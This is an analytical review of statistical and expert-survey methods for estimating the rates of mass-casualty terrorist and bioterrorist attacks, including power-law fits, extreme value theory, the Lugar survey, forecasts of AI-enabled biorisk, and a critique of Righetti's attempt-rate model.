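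Another argument favors Clauset and Woodard. Removing the 2001 attack makes sense when testing whether it was an outlier, but a forecast should use all the evidence, including that attack. The attack is strong evidence against any model that gave it almost no chance, unless it came from a different process than the other attacks did. In that case, the smaller attacks are also a poor guide to the next very large one.

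### Whether attacks are independent

Clauset and Woodard treat the size of each attack as an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Gill (2013) objects that terrorism changed too much over 40 years for this assumption to hold. For example, home-grown terrorism declined in Western Europe and increased in India. Schoenberg adds that attack sizes can follow a power law whether or not the attacks are independent, so a good fit to a power law isn't evidence that they are independent.

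If only the timing of attacks is clustered, the historical estimate still holds, because the analyst already knows how many attacks there were. The forecast is more vulnerable because the number of future attacks is unknown, and Mohler points out that this contributes more to its range of 4% to 94% than the choice of curve does. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* reports that civilian deaths in Syria were highly clustered, while England showed mainly a steady background rate, so one regional conflict can change the world total.

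Micah Zenko, of the Council on Foreign Relations, counts 28 attacks with more than 100 deaths in 2014, nearly as many as the 33 that Reich and Porter count over four decades. Most of the 2014 attacks that killed more than 50 people were in Nigeria and Iraq. With α = 2.4, 28 attacks with more than 100 deaths would have about a 24% chance of including one as large as the 2001 attack. Under the same power law, the risk in that one year was nearly as high as in three average decades between 1968 and 2007.

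White (2013) uses the assassinations of American presidents to show the danger of projecting past rates into the future. A forecaster in 1864, with no assassinations on record, would have expected none over the next 40 years, but three followed. By White's reckoning, a forecaster in 1902 would have expected five in the twentieth century, but there was one.

Clauset and Woodard replied that their method doesn't require independence and could include correlations between attacks if researchers understood them. They also found it puzzling that conflicts that vary so much produce such a regular distribution of sizes. This regularity is a reason to take the method seriously for conventional attacks, but because it is unexplained, nobody knows how far the pattern extends.

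### Extreme value theory

An earlier study allowed the distribution to change over time. Mohtadi and Murshid (2009), in *The risk of catastrophic terrorism*, used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that insurers and engineers use for floods and storms. They added up the deaths from terrorism worldwide on each day from 1968 to the start of 2006, took the deadliest day in each half-year, and fitted a curve to those maxima. The probability that a half-year's deadliest day stays at or below x deaths is

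G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

The parameter μ sets the typical size of the maximum, σ its spread and ξ the heaviness of the tail. In the version with constant parameters, μ = 25.2, σ = 31.6 and ξ = 0.99. For x = 1,000, G is 0.970, which gives a 3% chance per half-year, or 6% per year, that terrorists kill more than 1,000 people in one day. For more than 10,000 deaths, the formula gives 0.6% per year, about four times the power law's figure.

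The constant version of the model fitted badly because attacks had become deadlier, with the largest one-day death toll growing by an average of 6.8% a year. Mohtadi and Murshid therefore tried versions with trends and sudden breaks, such as one in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution and the siege of the Grand Mosque in Mecca. Across the models, the annual risk of a day with 1,000 deaths ranges from 0 to 24%, and the annual risk of a day with 10,000 deaths ranges from 0 to 6%. Mohtadi and Murshid describe 5,000 to 10,000 deaths as a credible worst case.

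Much of the range comes from whether they fitted the raw numbers of deaths or the logarithms. With the raw numbers, ξ was positive and the tail had no upper limit, while with the logarithms, ξ was negative and the tail had an upper limit. They suggest that the truth lies in between. Most of the raw fits also have ξ above 1, which makes the average size of the maximum infinite. Using such a fit in the expected-harm formula would give an infinite answer, or one that depended entirely on where the tail was cut off.

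Mohtadi and Murshid also compiled 450 chemical, biological and radiological incidents from 1950 to 2005, leaving out hoaxes. So few people died in these incidents that they modelled casualties (deaths and injuries) instead of deaths alone.

| Casualties in one day | Annual risk, CBRN weapons | Annual risk, other weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28% | 56% |
| 5,000 | 11% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 3% |

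CBRN weapons overtake conventional ones at the top of the table because casualties from them vary more, which gives the fitted curve a heavier tail. However, the casualty figures cannot be used as estimates of deaths. The 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, the best-known of these incidents, injured a great many people and killed 12.

A 2007 paper of theirs, summarised by START, forecast a CBRN attack on the scale of Tokyo by 2009 and a conventional or other attack with 1,000 deaths within ten years. The first did not happen, but the second did in 2014, when the Islamic State massacred well over 1,000 captives at Camp Speicher in Iraq. The forecast based on the larger record did better, though two cases are too few to prove much.

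### From bombs and guns to epidemics

All of these models estimate the rate of attacks, not attempts. The power law's 6% chance over 40 years corresponds to 0.0016 attacks per year that kill at least 10,000 people, with any weapon. If one attempt in 100 succeeded, that would mean 0.16 attempts per year, but the success rate has to be estimated from other evidence. Clauset and Woodard accept that their results are conditional on past efforts at prevention, since the data omit thwarted attacks. Attack sizes also don't show intent, so a failed attempt to kill thousands that kills 12 people looks the same in the data as a shooting meant to kill 12.

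Uncertainty also grows with the distance from the data. The margin of error on α is about 0.1 in each direction. Moving across that range changes the expected number of 2001-sized attacks by a factor of three, of 10,000-death attacks by a factor of four, and of million-death attacks by a factor of ten. This assumes that the power law is the right curve. Reich and Porter quote other statisticians as saying that such extrapolation "requires an act of faith" in the model.

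A power law without an upper limit implies that knives or guns could kill 10,000 or 100,000 people in one attack, and Mohler asks whether they ever could. The number of attackers, their time and their ammunition limit the toll, so the curve probably overstates the risk from these weapons. There is also little reason to trust the curve for a contagious agent. It could understate the risk, because deaths depend on how the agent passes between people and how well governments contain it. Mohtadi and Murshid concede that methods based on past frequencies are poorly suited to events nobody has seen, and note that the best forecast of a nuclear attack from such methods would be zero.

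With α = 2.4, only one in 630 attacks that kill at least 10,000 people would kill at least a million. If the true share for a contagious agent were one in ten, an analyst who relied on the power law would underestimate the rate of million-death attacks by a factor of 63, even if their rate for 10,000-death attacks were exactly right.

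## Expert forecasts of attack rates

Experts can use evidence that fitted curves leave out, such as how extremist groups recruit or what the police have found but never published. Booker notes in *Elicited Expert Knowledge* that expert judgment may be the only source of information about rare events for long periods. The value of a forecast depends on who made it, what question they answered and how accurate their earlier forecasts were.

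### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in non-proliferation and national security, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports the probabilities they gave for four kinds of attack.

| Attack | Median, 5 years | Mean, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Mean, 10 years |
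|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological terrorist attack | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

The nuclear question covered attacks by governments as well as terrorists, although 79% of respondents thought terrorists were more likely than governments to carry one out. Estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years ranged from 0% (one respondent) to 100% (four respondents).

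The survey's mean nuclear estimate of 29.2% is almost the same as the 29% in Bunn's numerical example. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Bunn's article cites the survey. Graham Allison was also a respondent, so the survey is not independent of his forecast either.

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, re-analysed Lugar's survey. Lugar and his staff had invited people they knew, and he warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. Some critics add that people who worry about a threat are more likely to specialise in it. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey, of which only 14 criticised its method or results.

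They also noticed suspiciously many answers around 50%. For a nuclear attack within ten years, 13 people chose a figure from 50% to 59%, compared with one in the range just below and one in the range just above. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. If all 13 answered exactly 50%, removing them and the four who answered 100% would lower the mean from 29% to 20%.

### What a quiet decade can test

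Booker and colleagues count no attack of any of the four kinds since 2005. This is certainly true of nuclear attacks but debatable for chemical ones, because the question gave no number for "numerous fatalities" and al-Qaeda in Iraq used chlorine in several deadly bombings in 2007.

The evidence is weak for their conclusion that the experts predicted poorly. The decade passed without a nuclear attack, which proves wrong only the four people who had put the chance of one at 100%. A forecaster who said 29.2% gave this outcome a 70.8% chance, and one who said 1% gave it a 99% chance, so it favours the second forecaster by only 1.4 to 1. Someone who had found the two equally credible should now give the second a 58% chance of being right, and it would take about nine such decades to favour that forecaster by 20 to 1.

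In an illustrative calculation, Booker and colleagues used the spread of the experts' answers as a prior and updated it on the absence of attacks. This lowered the estimated probability of a nuclear attack within ten years from 29.2% to 23.2%.

Taking all four weapons together gives a somewhat stronger test. If the four risks were independent, the mean forecasts would imply only a 20% chance that none of the attacks would happen in ten years. Lugar recognised that they were not independent and put the combined risk at up to 70%, but did not explain the calculation. A 70% risk leaves a 30% chance of no attacks, while a forecaster who had put the combined risk at 7% would have given that outcome a 93% chance. The absence of attacks therefore favours the lower forecast by about three to one, which is only a reason to suspect that the group was too pessimistic.

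Booker and colleagues also object that the ten-year forecasts are too low to be consistent with the five-year ones. At a constant rate, a 27.1% chance of a dirty bomb attack in five years becomes 46.9% in ten, but the experts' mean ten-year forecast was 39.8%. Disagreement among the experts could explain this gap even if each expert's own forecasts are consistent. Suppose one expert gives an attack no chance over five years and another gives it 50%. At constant rates, their ten-year forecasts are 0% and 75%, with a mean of 37.5%. Compounding their five-year mean of 25% gives a higher figure, 43.8%.

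### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the largest survey on AI and biological weapons. The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without any conditions and then under various assumptions about large language models (LLMs).

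| Assumption | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar forecasts. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts' 1.5% estimate may not apply now, because they made it when they thought this result was years away. They may have treated a high score as a sign of much broader abilities, which a model can lack even if it passes the test.

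A later survey gives some support to this reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had reached the threshold. The median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, although the respondents were different people than in the earlier survey and the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

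Parry and colleagues could also check some of the forecasts because they had asked about Active Site's laboratory trial before its results were known. The actual success rates were 6.6% with the internet alone and 5.2% with both the internet and AI.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |

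The specialists who knew most about the laboratory work were the least accurate, though the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The respondents also said how the results of a future laboratory trial would change their estimates. If 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the other group did, their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. That is only about double their earlier estimate, even though the AI group would have succeeded five times as often, presumably because they think laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles.

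### From an epidemic forecast to an attempt rate

None of these figures is an attempt rate, or even the rate of deliberate attacks. Parry and colleagues define "human-caused" to include accidental releases, so a forecaster's answer may depend on what they believe about the origin of the 1977 flu or COVID-19, neither of which is evidence of how often people attempt attacks. The question also doesn't exclude attacks by governments.

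If half of the 0.3% comes from deliberate attacks by non-state actors, the rate of successful attacks is 0.0015 per year. That means 0.015 attempts per year if one in ten succeeds, and 1.5 if one in 1,000 does.

A survey could instead ask what share of people would spend a month trying to build an epidemic weapon, which is much closer to an attempt rate. But the answers would have to be extremely small. In a population of 8 billion, one person in a billion per year means eight attempts a year, and one in 100 million means 80.

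It is also unclear who would be an expert on that question. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* separates topics on which experts know enough to support predictions from topics on which they do not. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 46% of the experts had studied a branch of biology and 26% medicine. That training helps them judge whether an attempt would succeed, but it gives them little special insight into how many people want to make one.

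### Very small probabilities

In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the initial forecasts were at or below 0.005% a year and a quarter were at or above 1%. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, those probabilities imply 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. A 50-year record with no such attack is consistent with both.

An earlier forecasting tournament, in 2022, found a similar divide. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters generally expected less catastrophic biological risk than experts did. The two groups' medians were close for natural pathogens (1% and 0.85%), the only kind with a long record of pandemics. For engineered pathogens, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) derives an annual extinction risk of 0.0002% from superforecasters' estimates and 0.0228% from experts', which is more than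 100 times as high.

Part of the difficulty is that people have no intuition for very small probabilities. Chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 both seem very unlikely, and everyday experience doesn't help people tell them apart. Such answers can't be told apart in Lugar's charts either, because every answer above zero and below 10% is in the same bar.

Practice on easier questions is only a partial remedy. A forecaster may be reliable at probabilities of 10% or 30% and still be wrong by a factor of 100 at very low ones. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 independent forecasts of "1 in 1,000", with none of the events occurring, to show that such events happen no more often than the forecaster says.

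Forecasters who are unsure of a number also tend to start from one they have already seen and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In the second round of the survey by Parry and colleagues, respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, and their answers fell within a much narrower range. Either learning from the trial or moving towards the group could have narrowed the range, so the agreement is not evidence that the new median is more accurate. Anchoring could also partly explain the repeated 0.3% if the second group knew the first group's result.

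The 15 respondents who predicted the trial most accurately might deserve more weight. Their median forecast of outbreak risk was 0.18%, but the middle half of their forecasts still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. Predicting how many novices will complete a task is also a different skill from predicting how many people will attempt mass murder.

### Median, mean and geometric mean

When forecasts differ this much, the method of combining them can matter more than any single forecast. Suppose five people put the annual risk of an attack at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is the middle answer, and the mean is the total divided by five. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and converting the result back to a percentage.

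| Forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0.12% |
| Highest lowered from 10% to 1% | 0.3% | 0.46% | 0.08% |
| Lowest reduced from 0.001% to 0.00001% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Lowest reduced to zero | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0 |

For an attack that kills a million people, the median of the original forecasts implies 3,000 expected deaths a year, the mean about 23,000 and the geometric mean 1,200. One person's forecast accounts for 88% of the mean. The geometric mean is sensitive to very low forecasts instead, and a single forecast of zero makes it zero. The median is less sensitive to a single extreme forecast, but it would not change if the two highest forecasters doubled their estimates.

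Whether to use the arithmetic or geometric mean depends on why the forecasters disagree. If only one of the five is right, and each is equally likely to be that one, the arithmetic mean is correct for the same reason that calculating expected harm requires the mean of a posterior. If all five are estimating the same rate with random error, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is a better estimate. Forecasters on real panels probably disagree for both reasons.

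Fifty years without an attack count heavily against the highest forecast. Weighting each forecast by the probability of 50 attack-free years if it were correct reduces the mean from 2.3% to 0.27%, which is close to the median. This weighting is justified only if the forecasters meant a constant rate and had not already allowed for the attack-free years. If someone forecasts 10% because of a new AI system, those years cannot refute the forecast, because it is about the future.

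A single summary also hides how much forecasters disagree. Righetti's model had eleven outside reviewers, and Righetti reports the medians of their low, central and high estimates, which is much more informative. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may give only a very broad plausible range, with no clear threshold for a regulator to use.

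### The Homeland Security assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security tried to get more detail from experts by breaking the forecast into parts. In 2006 it completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which it planned to repeat every two years. The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that begins with a group starting an attack and branches at each later choice or outcome. Experts estimated how often groups would start attacks, how likely the groups were to choose each agent and target, and how likely they were to get past each obstacle. A computer then combined these estimates along every path through the tree.

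The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the method. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) describes mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models that were needlessly complicated and far more detailed than the data could support. The reviewers' more basic objection was that the assessment did not treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries. Downes and Hobbs make the same objection about nuclear terrorism.

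Suppose experts expect one attempt a year, split evenly between weapons A and B, and each weapon works 10% of the time. The rate of successful attacks is then 0.1 per year. A new defence halves the success rate of weapon A. If we assume the even split still holds, the rate falls to 0.075, so the defence appears to prevent a quarter of successful attacks. But if the attackers notice the defence and all switch to weapon B, still making one attempt a year as the experts expected, the rate stays at 0.1 and the defence has prevented nothing.

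The Department of Homeland Security replied that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions.

### Whether an adaptive adversary has a probability

The review was part of a wider dispute over whether analysts should assign probabilities to terrorists' decisions at all. Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argued against the practice in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). Attackers look for information before they act, so they may know things that the defender's experts do not. Even an unbiased, well-calibrated expert's probability can then be a poor guide to what the attackers will do.

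Suppose ten groups a year consider attacking a building whose alarm fails 10% of the time. If they cannot check the alarm, all ten attack and one succeeds. If they can check it, nine give up and the one that finds it broken attacks successfully. Checking leaves the average number of successful attacks at one a year, but it cuts attempts from ten to one and raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 10% to 100%. An analyst who multiplied the one informed attempt by an alarm expert's correct 10% failure rate would estimate 0.1 successful attacks a year, a tenth of the true rate.

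Barry Ezell and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010) that a probability can describe the defender's uncertainty about an attacker, even if the attacker's decision is not random. This is a good answer to the claim that such probabilities are meaningless. Replacing these probabilities with a model of the attacker's choices would still require judgement, because someone has to estimate what the attacker wants and knows.

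JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, argued in *Rare Events* (2009) that nobody can validate a model that predicts events that have never happened, and saw no good reason to rely on an unvalidated model. This objection also applies to expert panels, and it would remain even if terrorists never adapted.

Brown and Cox's argument is strongest when a forecast guides defences that attackers can observe. It applies less to a forecast of how many attempts will occur worldwide under present conditions, since potential attackers are unlikely to change their plans because of a survey. The forecast of 0.4% with AI safeguards falls between these cases. Its accuracy depends on the experts' guess about what people would do if one AI system refused to help them.

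### Scenarios and underwriters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a different way to organise expert judgement about AI. A survey can only cover events its designers have thought of, and people tend to imagine future disasters that resemble past ones. In the proposed method, one team writes detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes, a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the results. The teams then repeat the process to cover more of the possible catastrophes.

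The underlying model is a compound Poisson process, in which events arrive at random and each causes a random loss. The total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. With separate scenarios, the expected annual loss is the sum of each scenario's rate multiplied by its average loss. An invented set of three shows how the calculation works.

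| Scenario | Rate per year | Loss per event | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| B | 0.001 | $50 billion | $50 million |
| C | 0.0001 | $1 trillion | $100 million |

The least likely scenario accounts for more than 60% of the total. If the underwriters had given it a rate of 1 in 100,000, the total would have been $70 million instead of $160 million. The total therefore depends most on a very low rate, which is the kind people find hardest to estimate.

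Carpenter and colleagues take their main precedent from American terrorism insurance. In 2024 a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radiological bomb at a specific street corner in Atlanta. The precedent supports only half of the proposal. Insurers could use the policies they had sold nearby to estimate their losses if the attack happened, but they have no comparable records for estimating how often someone would attempt it.

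Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the scenario writers separate from the underwriters, which is sensible because people who have spent weeks on a scenario may come to believe in it. The group also expects detailed scenarios to restrain exaggerated fears, since an underwriter can examine each step in the story. But detail can also increase those fears, because a vivid account often seems more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes the exact story less likely.

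The number of scenarios can also distort the total. If underwriters never go below 0.1% a year for anything they consider possible, ten scenarios total at least 1% and 100 total at least 10%, even if the writers have only divided the same threat into smaller pieces. Precursor estimates have the opposite problem, because dividing a path into more stages lowers the estimate. The remedy is similar. Underwriters should first set a rate for the whole category of attack and then divide it among the scenarios, leaving a share for those that nobody has written.

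## How one AI bioterrorism model set its attempt rate

Righetti based the attempt rate in a model of AI and bioterrorism on case counts, comparisons with other violence, and an expert survey. Righetti also published the working, so readers can follow the estimate and see what other choices would have given. The model covers "lone wolf epidemic terrorism", in which one person or a very small group releases a virus that kills at least 10,000 people. It excludes larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo. According to almauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Cassidy Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, think the field concentrates too much on this scenario.

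### The six parameters

The model multiplies six numbers: how many people have the education and money to try (A), what share of them could make a known virus in a laboratory (L), what share of those could also carry out the rest of the plan (O), what share would try in a given year (R), how often a release becomes an epidemic (E), and how many people an epidemic kills (D). The first four differ among three groups.

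| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus (L) | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Could carry out the rest of the plan (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People who could do both | 22,000 | 100,000 | 49,000 |
| Would try in a given year, per million people (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Righetti puts E at 20% and D at 2.5 million deaths for every group. (Multiplying the first three rows gives fewer capable people than the fourth row, which probably holds averages from Righetti's simulations.)

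In terms of the expected-harm formula, the attempt rate is A × R and the chance of success is L × O × E. The evidence for A is fairly good, but no comparable statistics support R. For PhDs, Righetti starts from the 2,600 relevant doctorates that American universities award each year. Multiplying by 16 for the years of graduates counted, by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world gives about 87,000, which Righetti raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private data.

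Righetti calls R the "radicalization rate" and counts only people who make at least one month of serious effort, which is a low bar for sustained work. This excludes people who merely tell a pollster that a pandemic would be a good thing, and people who would press a button to start one but would never work towards it.

### Recorded cases

Righetti's appendix expresses R as one attempt per so many person-years. It starts with START's database, which has 48 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. In 13 of them the agent was not a toxin, which explains the gap between the counts of 48 and 13. START knows the education of only about half of these people, and at least half of those had a degree. Righetti therefore attributes half of the 13 cases to about 21 million science graduates over 30 years:

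(13 × 0.5)/(21 million × 30) = about 1 in 100 million

Presumably few of the 13 wanted an agent that causes epidemics, so the true rate could be much lower. Righetti expects unrecorded attempts to offset this, partly because the database lists only three plots at the earliest stage, which seems too few.

Hadshar's case studies give a lower rate. Hadshar looked for organisations that might have pursued an epidemic agent if able to, and found one strong case (Aum Shinrikyo) and six possible ones, including R.I.S.E., al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. Allowing for the doubtful cases, Hadshar estimates that there were about 2.5 such organisations between 1970 and 2024, a rate of 1 in 450 million. Righetti thinks the true rate is higher because the list misses plots that ended early. But most of the seven cases are groups, which the model excludes, and dividing a number of groups by a number of graduates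 does not give the rate at which individuals act alone.

Righetti also considers the philosopher Torres's list of 15 people and groups who wished to destroy humanity, and accepts about three as close parallels. From these, Righetti supposes that between 0.5 and three science graduates would pursue epidemic terrorism over 20 years, or between 1 in 800 million and 1 in 140 million.

### Other kinds of violence

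Righetti asks whether epidemic terrorism is likely to be more or less common than each of the other rare crimes for which better records exist.

| Event | Count | One per this many person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 6 since 1970 | 3 million |
| American serial killers, 1980s peak | 768 | 3 million |
| American serial killers, early 2010s | 117 | 20 million |
| American mass shootings | 845 in 1976–2018 | 12 million |
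| Public mass shootings only | 158 in 1976–2018 | 66 million |
| Plots to assassinate an American president | 32 since the Second World War | 400 million |

Righetti judges epidemic terrorism to be more than ten times rarer than pilot suicides, mass shootings and serial killing, but is less sure how it compares with assassination plots. Bioterrorism is probably rarer than those too, but killing a sitting president is a very specific aim, so Righetti treats 1 in 400 million as reasonably close to a best guess.

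None of these crimes closely resembles epidemic terrorism. A pilot can act on impulse, while making a weapon takes at least a month. The shooting figures also include only people who carried out an attack, whereas R includes everyone who gave up after a month. Epidemic attacks could therefore be far rarer than public shootings even if attempts are only somewhat rarer.

### Extreme beliefs

Another approach starts from people whose beliefs might justify causing an epidemic. Righetti considers apocalyptic groups, people who hate humanity and radical environmentalists, and estimates their numbers by comparing the sizes of their online communities with those of mainstream movements. The median estimate is 330,000 Americans, of whom 27,000 would support violence.

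Righetti estimates how many would act by looking at other extremists. Each year about one in 6,300 American supporters of jihadist violence joined a foreign terrorist organisation, and about one in 650,000 supporters of far-right violence killed someone. Righetti uses a range of 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 600,000 and assumes that between 10% and 50% of those who act would try to cause a pandemic. Multiplying these figures gives a median of 0.1 attempts a year in the United States, or one per 2.1 billion person-years. The mean is 0.46 attempts a year, or about one per 460 million person-years, because a few simulated values are very high.

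Righetti treats this method as a lower bound because it covers only three ideologies and excludes people who act without one. But the assumption of 10% to 50% could easily make the estimate too high. CBRN weapons account for 0.24% of the incidents in the Global Terrorism Database. If believers chose their weapons as other terrorists do, the estimate would fall by a factor of at least 40. People who want to reduce the human population have more reason than most to prefer a disease, but there are no data on how much more.

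### The survey's attempt rates

Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute survey, which Righetti co-authored, also estimated what proportion of each group would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon with the intention of killing more than 10,000 people. The medians were about 1 in 100,000 for biology PhDs and 1 in 10 million for non-experts.

These medians imply 1.5 attempts a year by PhDs and 22 by everyone else in Righetti's populations, or about 700 in total over 30 years. Two respondents answered 1 in 1,000, which would mean 150 attempts a year by PhDs alone. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question and uses the survey only as an upper limit.

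### The rates Righetti chose

Righetti gives the comparisons more weight than the survey and settles on these values.

| Group | Attempts per million people per year | 90% interval | One attempt per this many person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.3 | 0.03–3 | 3.3 million |
| Science graduates | 0.03 | 0.003–0.3 | 33 million |
| Others | 0.01 | 0.003–0.3 | 100 million |

The interval for "others" looks like a copying error, because it is identical to the one for science graduates even though the central value is a third as large.

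These rates are much higher than most of the evidence in the appendix. The appendix averages its incident-based and belief-based estimates and concludes that the rate for a given person is 1 in 1 billion, with a range from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 5 billion. The rate chosen for science graduates is 30 times that best guess, and the rate for PhDs is 300 times. (The appendix also says that 1 in 1 billion means one attempt every 25 years among 20 million graduates. It means one every 50 years, and 25 years would require a rate of 1 in 500 million.)

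The chosen rates are also hard to reconcile with Righetti's judgement about other crimes. In the model, a science graduate is about twice as likely to attempt epidemic terrorism as an American adult is to commit a public mass shooting, and someone with a PhD is about as likely to attempt it as an airline pilot is to crash a plane deliberately. Righetti had judged the rate of epidemic terrorism to be less than a tenth of the rate of either crime. The month-long threshold explains some of the gap, because it counts people who give up, but Righetti does not give an adjustment this large.

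The PhD rate matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Righetti argues that biologists are more aware of the option and, because they are more likely to succeed, more likely to try. Someone who expects a year's work and a 1% chance of success has less reason to start than someone who expects three months' work and a 20% chance. Righetti also cites Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected of the 2001 letter attacks, but anthrax does not spread from person to person, and one suspect is not enough to estimate a rate.

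If no biology PhD attempted epidemic terrorism in the past 30 years, the record for 150,000 PhDs is zero attempts in 4.5 million person-years. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.67 attempts per million person-years. At Righetti's rate of 0.3 per million, the expected number of attempts would be 1.35, with a 26% chance of none. Zero attempts would therefore be consistent with the chosen rate, but also with one a hundred times lower.

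### The error in the assassination figure

The main text contains a mistake that may have raised the chosen values. Its table of evidence gives the rate of presidential assassination plots as about 32 per 400 million person-years, while the appendix gives 1 in 400 million. The inputs show which is right. With 32 plots, an average of 175 million American adults and about 80 years since the war:

32/(175 million × 80) = 1 in 438 million

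The appendix is correct. The main table seems to have counted the plots twice, by dividing the number of plots by a denominator that had already been divided by that number. The table gives a rate of 0.08 per million, which Righetti rounds to 0.1. The correct rate is 0.0023 per million, so the table's figure is about 35 times too high before rounding.

A smaller error triples the rate for recorded cases. The main table converts two cases in 30 years to 2 per 200 million person-years, or 0.01 per million. But 20 million science graduates over 30 years make 600 million person-years, so the rate should be 0.0033 per million.

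Righetti gives no formula for deriving the chosen rates from the evidence, so it is unclear how much these errors mattered. The chosen rate for science graduates, 0.03, is roughly the geometric mean of the table's 0.01 and 0.1. If Righetti picked it as a value between those two, the same approach would have given about 0.003 with the corrected figures.

With the correction, three of the methods agree closely. Hadshar's cases give 1 in 450 million, the assassination plots give 1 in 438 million and the mean of the belief-based estimate is 1 in 460 million. Some of this agreement is luck, since each method involves guesses that could be wrong by a factor of ten. Still, about 1 in 450 million is a better-supported starting point for the general population than the 1 in 33 million that Righetti uses for science graduates.

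### The baseline under other rates

We can see how much R matters by repeating Righetti's multiplication with each of these rates, keeping the numbers of capable people and the 20% chance of an epidemic the same. With the chosen rates, the 22,000 capable PhDs contribute 0.0066 attacks a year, the 100,000 science graduates 0.0030 and the 49,000 others 0.0005. The total is 0.0101 attacks a year, and multiplying by the 20% chance gives 0.0020 epidemics a year, or 0.2%. Righetti's simulations give a median of 0.15%.

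The other rows below are new calculations, not results that Righetti published.

| Source of R | Rate used | Epidemics per year | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix's overall best guess | 1 in 1 billion | 0.003% | 29,000 years |
| Hadshar's case studies | 1 in 450 million | 0.008% | 13,000 years |
| START's recorded cases | 1 in 100 million | 0.03% | 2,900 years |
| Righetti's chosen values | 0.3, 0.03 and 0.01 per million | 0.2% | 500 years |
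| Survey medians | 1 in 100,000 for PhDs, 1 in 10 million for others | 4.7% | 21 years |

The risk is about 600 times higher using the survey than using the case studies, although the assumptions about what people can do and how a virus spreads are the same in every row. It is almost 1,400 times higher using the survey than using the appendix's best guess. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the case studies imply about 190 expected deaths a year and the survey about 117,000.

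The survey row is hard to believe, partly because it is far above the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert estimate of 0.3% a year for all human-caused epidemics, although that estimate uses a higher death threshold. Either the respondents think attempts are much less likely to succeed than Righetti does, or they gave attempt rates without working out what those rates imply.

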